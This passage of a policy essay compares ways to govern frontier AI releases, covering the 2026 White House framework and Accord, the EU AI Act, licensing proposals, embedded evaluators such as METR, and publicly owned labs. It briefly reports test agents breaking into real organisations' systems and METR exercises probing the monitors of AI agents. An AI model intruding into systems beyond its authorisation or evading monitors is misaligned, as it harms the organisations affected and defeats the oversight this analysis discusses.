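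More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a process giving the government priority access to frontier models must be open to the public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could prepare for a published hacking test and attackers might learn from it. Those reasons don't apply to the timetable, the rules for choosing partners, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a finding. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

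Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reads the June order as giving Washington an exclusive preview. If the British institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it would have to wait up to 30 days while American agencies examined a model. That would weaken one of the few sources of government testing outside the United States.

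### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the two-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. It calls for four layers of control at each company: technical measures to monitor its models, an internal team to check that the measures work, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

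The first layer asks companies to make sure their models do not break into computer systems during training or deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models did something like this during testing. The accord therefore covers some pre-release dangers that a rule about release alone would miss.

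The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. The auditors would fail the tests of separate appointment and budget, and the accord gives them no power to stop anything.

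CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance. The auditors may start work a month before they have an agreed minimum to audit against. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, and the new dates do not make it binding.

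| Step | Who decides | Who can question the decision | Standard | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The developer | CAISI, as far as the agreement allows | None published | Voluntary changes to the model |
| June order and framework | The NSA's director on which models count, the developer on whether to take part | Other officials and Congress | Classified | None that a company can enforce under the order |
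| Fable 5 letter | The Commerce Department | Congress and, within limits, the courts | None published | The company lost access to its market; officials faced political criticism |
| GPT-5.6 request | OpenAI, after two White House offices asked | Nobody had a formal role | Abilities like those of Mythos, according to a source | None stated |
| White House Accord | The companies | Auditors and board committees that the companies choose | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | None in law |

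### A real hazard and no statute

The best defence of the government is that it faced a new danger with poor tools. Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws only two months before Fable 5 made a related model available to hundreds of millions of people. Congress had provided no procedure for stopping a dangerous release, and if Amazon's technique had unlocked the model's full abilities, a new law would have come too late. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) blames the 18-day shutdown on the lack of a trusted way to evaluate such risks, which left officials to choose between blunt measures and doing nothing.

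A short suspension can also be sensible even when the evidence of danger is weak because, as in the worked example, wrongly withholding a capability does limited harm. This holds only if someone checks the evidence quickly and ends the suspension if the danger turns out to be small. The government ended this one within three weeks.

Some critics accept part of this defence. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes the government's moves as scrambles that were "neither Machiavellian nor malicious".

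Lack of time explains what happened in June much better than it explains the August decision to keep the framework private, which officials made after spending two months writing it.

### Objections from several sides

Many people suspected that the Fable 5 letter was meant to punish Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February, when the department tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and said they proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models.

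The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against the idea that officials only wanted to hurt Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its launch. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act, the refusal would explain the difference. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated Anthropic more harshly because it refused or because it was unpopular.

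The Center for American Progress warns that secret rules could also allow favouritism. A president could make one political party a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or delay one company's model while approving that of a rival in which his family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but House Democrats are investigating a possible conflict of interest in Lutnick's department, which houses CAISI and runs export controls. They are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions in a case about chip exports, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure.

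Some conservatives fear that government control of AI releases could threaten free speech. Before the June order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that an administration able to delay a company's revenue could start by asking for safety measures and end by influencing what its models may produce. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has the same fear.

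RANE, a risk-analysis firm, thinks the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign customers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. Large companies have already read the rules, while a start-up that doesn't know the threshold for review cannot plan a launch around it. But if the framework applies only to the most advanced closed models, most start-ups will never have to submit a model.

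People who want stronger safety rules were among the angriest. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, called the new system the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and acted only after a model was in use. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a *Transformer* article by a supporter of AI oversight, argues that the shutdown also took tools away from defenders. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to its partners only for defensive cybersecurity, and they lost access along with everyone else.

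### A new Congress

Several senators had written to the administration for information about the framework by the time the Center for American Progress published its critique. As members of the minority party, they had little power to compel answers.

That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas there will be. They have not decided whether a special committee or the existing ones will investigate. Congress can force officials to explain the Fable 5 letter. It can also pass the missing statute, though the president could veto it.

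### The powers of the European Commission

The European Union sets out its powers over AI models in a public law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that its model will meet it. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

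If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and request access to the model, giving its reasons. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could start enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, a day after the deadline for the American framework.

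The four questions have much better answers under the Act than under anything the US government did in 2026. The Commission decides, and the threshold and duties are public. The developer can respond before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. In a case like Fable 5, the company would have received a first formal demand stating its legal basis and purpose, instead of a letter without details.

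This procedure would also have taken longer, which could matter if a jailbreak did unlock dangerous abilities. The Act does not require approval before release, so attackers may already have a model when the Commission begins examining it. The Act's duties for systemic-risk models apply to open models, unlike the reported American framework, but an order to recall published weights would achieve little.

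A model that a company uses only internally may fall largely outside the Act, which mainly covers models on the European market. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not settle a dispute over an intelligence agency's use of a model. The Commission also has a conflict of interest because, like the old Atomic Energy Commission, it promotes the industry it supervises, including by funding European AI companies and computing centres.

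## Approval by an outside body while developers stay private

A country can leave its AI companies in private hands and have an outside body judge the safety of their models. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would do this in the United States. Most would have outsiders examine the most capable models, but they differ on who should pay the examiner and whether the examiner could block a release.

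### A regulator that the industry funds

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The framework proposes a standards body like FINRA, a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers and answers to a federal agency, the SEC. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Industry would provide most of the money, because testing needs a lot of computing power and staff whom the companies also want to hire.

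At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models to the outside body for testing up to 30 days before release, much as they may under Executive Order 14409. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could cover foreign and open models, which the White House framework reportedly leaves out. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so companies could not train their models to pass them.

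The essay does not say who would appoint the board, what would happen if testing took longer than 30 days, or who would hear an appeal. A broker disciplined by FINRA can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits what a private body may do without government supervision. An AI standards body that refused releases might need a similar check, which would have to be much faster because a model may be out of date within a year.

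### Evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a law that would require CAISI, once it had enough staff and money, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, so there would be no refusals to appeal. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

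An evaluator without a veto has less reason to be overcautious, and a president cannot use it to block a company's product as punishment. The public would also find out when a developer had ignored a warning, which CAISI's current agreements do not guarantee. But a company will still go ahead with a release if it expects the gains to outweigh the losses, including any harm from bad publicity.

If a missed deadline counts as approval, a Congress or president that disliked the tests could also defeat them by keeping the office small, much as empty seats have weakened the board that oversees nuclear weapons plants. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and thinks it needs at least $100 million. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, an understaffed office could hold back safe models without deciding to. A law could instead let the developer release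 the model to selected defenders after a missed deadline, with general release on a fixed later date unless the evaluator objected.

OpenAI also wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their published safety frameworks and met their legal duties. It proposes this as part of a federal law that would build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. An annual audit could reveal that a developer had broken a commitment, though perhaps months after the relevant release.

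OpenAI wants the federal law to replace these state laws where they cover the same risks. Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accepts this only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes them as a minimum and notes that Amodei opposes broad limits on state law.

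### Power to refuse

In a memo, Sexton, who works for the centrist think tank Third Way, calls for a law barring the public release of any model that fails a review. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could run the review, after consulting intelligence agencies. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model before everyone else. Any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. The memo sets no deadline for the review and names nobody to hear appeals.

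Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years over decisions that AI companies make in months. Giving the executive branch the final decision would also invite the kind of interference that many people saw in the Fable 5 letter. Sexton answers that the White House already has a veto in practice, so a law would at least make that veto more predictable.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous releases, with fines that are based on a company's global revenue and rise for repeat offences. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The developer would choose at least one qualified evaluator to review its tests and publish the result. This reviewer would depend on the company, unlike the government, which would have the power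 to stop a release.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which has weapons experts and secure computers. Developers would have to give the department any information it requested, including a model's code and weights. Anyone who deployed an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but developers would not have to pass a test. The department would also have to propose a permanent system to Congress.

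Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It relies on private verifiers, which the government would license and the developers would pay. According to Sexton, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the bill would not require anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether it should reach the public.

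Unless they become law first, both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

### When the company picks its examiner

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a more voluntary system in 2025. The government would license private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. That protection would give companies a reason to accept oversight, and private specialists may be able to update their standards faster than an agency can.

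The legal protection could also make companies less careful. In the earlier example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm from a disaster will accept a risk of up to 1%. If certification halves its share of the harm, it will accept up to 2%. The certifier's standards must therefore remove more risk than the protection adds. Certifiers that compete for clients will have some reason to set easy standards, so the government would have to be willing to cancel a lax certifier's licence.

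Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning millions from it. They suggest that AI laboratories pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory pays its own examiner directly. The examiner would still not be wholly independent, because it would need the laboratories' cooperation and would probably hire people who had worked for them.

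### Evaluators inside the building

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic adopted this part of the plan without waiting for its rivals. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, these *embedded evaluators* should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

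By 15 October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had desks, computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors saw, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details. METR may publicly disagree with a removal, without revealing what the company removed.

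Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought considerable control over what reviewers could say because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies also choose their evaluators, so those evaluators fail the appointment test of independence.

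METR is more financially independent of AI companies. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A company therefore cannot cut METR's pay over an unwelcome finding, but it could offer less access next time.

Inside access has already produced useful results. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in which staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor a company's AI agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that were new to the companies' outside reviewers. Evaluators can also be targets themselves, as in 2026, when attackers stole one of METR's keys for using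 public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information.

Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors, unlike these evaluators, can escalate from warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Even strong powers may not prevent a failure. The Swiss regulator had many of them and was concerned about Credit Suisse for years, but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

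Their own proposal starts with a *decision register*. Before any important decision, the laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who was making the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The laboratory would add the outcome later. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary that named the person responsible but not those who objected. Such a register would have shown who decided to restrict Mythos Preview and whether OpenAI's safety committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

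A laboratory could start a register alone, but the register would not stop any work. Rosenbacke and colleagues would later add a contract giving a supervisor the power to stop work, but only for a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. An independent body would have to approve any extension of an emergency stop. The developer would have a fast right of appeal, although Rosenbacke and colleagues do not say who would hear it. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea.

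| Design | Who chooses and pays the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Can it block a release? | If it misses a deadline | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body like FINRA | Appointment unspecified; mostly industry money | Models before release | Yes, after the voluntary stage | No rule proposed | No rule proposed |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | The government | Models and safeguards before release | No | The developer may release | Not needed, since there is no refusal |
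| Third Way's mandatory vetting | The government, or developers paying licensed verifiers | Models and safeguards throughout development | Yes | No rule proposed | No rule proposed |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chooses; METR raises its own money | Most internal systems | No | No deadline | METR can dispute removals in public |
| Supervisor under contract | An independent body, from a common fund | Internal systems and full decision records | Yes, for listed actions | The concern moves up a level | Fast appeal, to an unnamed body |

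### A flaw in the second week

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model that has passed every test. A week later, researchers find a way around its safeguards that could help criminals attack hospitals. A rival plans to release a similar model in three days. The developer could switch its model off while it works on a fix, but its customers might move to the rival, whose model could have the same flaw.

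Approval before release does not help with the first model, which has already been approved. Under OpenAI's blueprint, its developer would have to report a serious incident, but CAISI could not make the developer withdraw the model or stop the rival's launch. An embedded evaluator might learn of the flaw quickly and publish a warning, but it could not order a suspension, and its confidentiality promises might keep it from telling the rival what to look for.

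The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model. But a verifier that used its full 72 hours would report on the day of the rival's launch. It would also have to judge the risk both imminent and catastrophic, which might be hard in three days. If the rival used a different verifier, perhaps nobody would check its model for the same flaw. The secretary could then restrict only one company for a weakness that both shared.

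A single body that tests every developer has an advantage here, because in the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan it could try the new attack on the rival's model and refuse to pass the model if the attack worked. The body would need to add a test for the attack within hours, since quarterly updates would be too slow. Hassabis would have developers work with the body on serious flaws found after release, but he does not say that it could order a model's withdrawal. The contract proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues has a similar gap, because its suggested list of actions that a supervisor can stop includes releasing a model but not continuing to offer one.

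Third Way's plan comes closest to covering the whole case because its oversight continues after release and its decisions can be reversed. The reviewer could suspend the first model and hold back the second until both were fixed. The developer would also be more willing to report the flaw, because it would not lose customers to a rival with the same problem. To limit wrongful withholding, the suspension could end after a few days unless the reviewer published its reasons and a judge allowed it to continue.

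### Is a release licence censorship?

A law that lets officials refuse a release may violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. American courts apply a heavy presumption against a *prior restraint*, an order that stops someone from publishing something before it comes out. The government failed to overcome that presumption in 1971, when the Supreme Court allowed newspapers to print the Pentagon Papers.

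Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could argue that they too are expression, or at least information that other researchers need to discuss the model.

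The government could reply that it is regulating what the weights do. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed. The government's case would be even stronger for a hosted model, because it would be restricting a service that runs on the company's computers, and the company could still publish research about how the model works.

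Courts can also uphold a licensing system if it has the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban and prove that it was justified. The court also had to rule promptly. If judges applied the same standard to AI models, a proposal without a deadline or an appeal could be struck down. OpenAI's blueprint largely avoids the problem because CAISI could not refuse anything.

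The Supreme Court has not decided whether model weights are speech, so nobody can be sure how it would rule on a law requiring outside approval. A narrow law would have the best chance of being upheld. Officials could much more easily defend testing whether a model can hack a power station than reviewing the political opinions it expresses.

### Danger before release

A second objection is that approval at release comes too late for some of the worst risks. METR made this argument in a January 2025 post, "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment". Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a later example at OpenAI, where engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from test agents in May 2026 but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which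 its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A rule about public release would not have applied to any of these tests.

Refusing to approve a release could increase the danger. A company barred from selling a model can still use it to write code and help train the next one, and may devote more computing power to that work if it has no customers to serve.

Supporters of a release gate can answer that the reviewer would influence earlier decisions, because it could refuse to approve any model that its developer had not properly controlled and monitored during training. This works as long as the company wants to sell the model, but it would have little effect on a company that expected to gain more by keeping its best system to itself.

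Other parts of the proposals apply directly to work inside the company. OpenAI's blueprint would require regular assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, covering powerful models in internal use and progress towards self-improving AI. The assessors could not stop the work, but emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could. The contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would also let a supervisor halt large training runs or keep AI agents inside a closed test environment.

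A supervisor also needs time to understand one model before the company builds the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a new generation of models and how long an independent team takes to check it. If a laboratory finishes a generation every four months and a single team needs six months to review each one, then after a year the laboratory will have built three generations and the team will have reviewed one. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished reviews "review debt", and want laboratories to state in advance which checks must be complete before the next major step.

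Reviews can easily fall behind new models, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. METR published its assessments of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after it had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

Pausing a training run would give reviewers time to catch up, but the company would fall behind any rivals that carried on. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that these pauses take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed the contract. Even then, a laboratory could withdraw or move its work to another country, which is one reason they want a law to follow. That law would have to rely on people with access to the company's systems, because a training run, unlike a product launch, can begin without outsiders noticing.

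## Public ownership of frontier AI with a private operator

If a frontier AI developer were run as a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility, the state would own the models and computers, and a company, university or nonprofit would do the work. The government would know when a training run began because the run would use its computers, and it could stop the run without going to court. Many proposals for "public" or "nationalised" AI are much more limited, and some would leave release decisions with the companies.

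### Five proposals

The most modest proposal is a public laboratory that only tests and advises. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists asks the Commerce Department to sponsor a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). It would develop ways to measure AI models, look for security weaknesses and advise on export controls. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. The laboratory would not own frontier models or approve releases, so it could improve the evidence available for release decisions but would not change who makes them.

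Governments can also gain control over companies without buying them, which many writers call *soft nationalisation*. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the United States will do this in stages. Officials would first require reports and tests, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring the companies into classified work and claim priority use of their computing power. According to the article, an outright takeover would be a last resort after a crisis, and the companies will probably end up like private weapons makers, which keep their shareholders but depend heavily on the state.

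Some politicians also want the public to own shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed 50% public stakes in the big AI companies, and President Trump said he would look into public investment (Dolan, *Automatic for the people?*). The government had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Sam Altman has floated the idea that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to the public (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Sanders also wants seats on the companies' boards, which Altman's idea does not include (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*).

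A 5% government stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. The government would have very little say over releases, and it would have a financial reason to want the company's products on sale. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) supports small public stakes as a way to share the gains from AI, but warns against letting the state act as shareholder, customer and regulator at once. Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights.

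A centralised national project would go much further. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should have one. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more freedom to act. Staff would report to the board at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Both engineers and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

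The proposal also includes internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a channel for dissent. A surrogate would argue an objector's case so that the objector could stay anonymous, and the process would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it. Such a channel might have helped before the *Challenger* launch, when the engineers' objection never reached the officials who made the final decision.

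Several countries could own a frontier AI project together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. Nine founding countries would own the project's AI models and hire companies to develop them. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train a model without the project's approval.

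The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Deploying a model or publishing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, although the draft treaty leaves out the second condition. The United States could therefore block a release by itself but not approve one. To stop it from taking the models, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and expects many details to be wrong.

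In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would keep AI developers private but encourage people and governments around the world to buy their shares. The host government could still block dangerous products, but it would promise not to seize the companies or force out foreign shareholders. Bostrom thinks that existing property law may be more reliable than a hastily designed institution, and that rival countries would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned.

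In *AI #195*, Zvi notes Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, a step towards Bostrom's model. But the founders keep a majority of the votes on most matters, so foreign buyers get a much larger share of the profit than of the control. The company also still has commercial reasons to release its models.

| Proposal | Who owns the models | Who builds them | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|
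| National AI Laboratory | The companies | The companies | The companies |
| Soft nationalisation | The companies, perhaps with a public stake | The companies | The companies, under growing government pressure |
| Centralised US project | The government, or companies under its control | Project staff | Project leaders, with a binding expert board |
| Intelsat for AGI | The international project | Companies under contract | Two-thirds of votes and of founders |
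| Open global investment | Companies with shareholders worldwide | The companies | The companies, unless the host government objects |

### How likely is a government project?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy tried to estimate this. They made private estimates, saw one another's reasoning and some historical data, discussed their disagreements, and then revised their figures without having to reach a consensus.

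The forecasters predicted who would build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. They counted a project as government-led only if the US government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model to deploy as it wished.

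Assuming that someone in the United States builds AIR-10 first, by the end of 2035, the average estimate of the chance that a government-led project would build it was 34%. The average 90% confidence interval was 11% to 61%.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
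| A private project that the government takes over midway | 4% |
| One company that the government compels to do the work | 3% |

A GOCO laboratory such as Lawrence Livermore counts as a government laboratory here, so a new one that built the whole system would belong to a category given only a 4% chance. A GOCO laboratory could also take part in a consortium or finish a project that the government had taken over. If the government led, the participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project.

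These figures are informed guesses from a small group. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, and discussion hardly changed anyone's estimate. The historical evidence was also mixed. Among 35 American innovations, the government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of the past AI developments. The workshop took place before the interventions of 2026, but none of those would have counted because they restricted finished models rather than deciding whether to build them.

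### A contract for a public model

Suppose Congress creates a civilian AI agency, which hires an operator to build an advanced model. The law and the contract could include these terms:

1. The agency owns the weights, the training records and the computers. No copy of the weights may leave its sites without approval.
2. The operator is a nonprofit with no other AI business. It hires the staff, trains the model and tests it. If the agency replaces the operator, the staff may stay and the weights do not move.
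3. An independent board decides whether anyone outside the laboratory may use the model, including other government agencies. It can also stop internal use. Its members have fixed terms, their own budget and technical staff, and they remain in office until successors arrive.
4. The agency pays the operator's costs and a fixed fee of, say, $200 million a year. The fee is the same whether the model has ten users or 100 million. Good work earns a longer contract, and any income from selling access goes to the Treasury.

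Because its fee is fixed, the operator gains no money from release, unlike the commercial developer in the earlier worked example, which accepted any risk below 1%. If the operator had to pay for any of the harm, it would always prefer to withhold. If the government indemnifies the operator, as it does its nuclear contractors, it has no money at stake either way, and its advice depends on the judgement and professional pride of its staff.

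The agency might then be the one with a reason to sell. The public gatekeeper in the same example stood to gain only 0.8 of credit from a release, and accepted risks of up to 0.08%. If the agency also kept the sales income of 1, it would gain 1.8 and accept risks of up to 0.18%. That is still below society's limit of 0.4%. But if secrecy let the agency escape nine-tenths of the blame, its limit would rise to 1.8%, above the private developer's. Sending the income to the Treasury weakens this temptation, though politicians may still want the money.

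### Three disputes

The contract would matter most when the operator and the agency disagreed. For example, the operator might think the model is unsafe while the agency wants to release it before an election. At a weapons laboratory, the government could overrule its contractor. Under this contract, the operator would put its objection in writing, and the board would have to hear it before voting. If the board approved the release, it would publish its reasons and the operator would keep its fee.

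Because the agency owns the weights, it could hire someone else to run the model. But it would still need people who understood the model. If most of the operator's staff threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, they could block an agency decision even though the contract gave them no veto.

A president who could not persuade the board might leave its seats empty, so the law should treat a board without a quorum as having refused to publish the weights. The law could still let the remaining members approve hosted access for a few selected defenders, since the agency could later revoke that access.

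In the second dispute, an intelligence agency asks for a copy of the model to break into foreign networks and wants the request kept secret. The contract treats the agency as an outside user, so the agency needs the board's permission. Board members with security clearances could allow a particular use for a limited time, on the laboratory's machines, and read the logs. They should be much more reluctant to hand over a copy of the weights, because they could not monitor what happened to it on the agency's computers. Each year, they could publish how many secret uses they had approved, without describing the uses.

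This protection is weaker than it looks. The president chooses the board members and commands the agency that wants the model, and few outsiders would know if somebody broke the rule. If the Defense Department owned the project, it would also be the main user, and its lawyers might decide which uses the board could see.

If a private rival releases a similar model while the board is still testing the public one, the operator loses no income by waiting, so it has less reason to hurry than a company would have. Its researchers may still hate coming second, and politicians may worry about falling behind.

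The board should consider what releasing the public model would add to a rival's release. If anyone can already download an equivalent model, withholding the public one prevents little harm, and releasing it might help defenders. If the rival sells only hosted access with safeguards, publishing the public model's weights could still add a great deal of danger. The contract gives the board no power over the rival. To regulate the rival, the government would need a separate law, such as one requiring every developer to hold a licence or one imposing the limit on outside training that Forethought proposes.

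### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The weapons laboratories are a useful precedent in some ways. They show that the state can own hazardous work while private organisations supply the expertise, and that a laboratory can survive a change of operator. Nuclear weapons and AI also both pose dangers before any release.

The most obvious difference from the Manhattan Project, which built new sites with government money, is that private companies already own most of the advanced chips and the leading models. The Cairo Review points out that a government takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, might allow the government to claim most of the necessary computing power without buying the companies. Lawyers disagree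 about whether this would work in practice.

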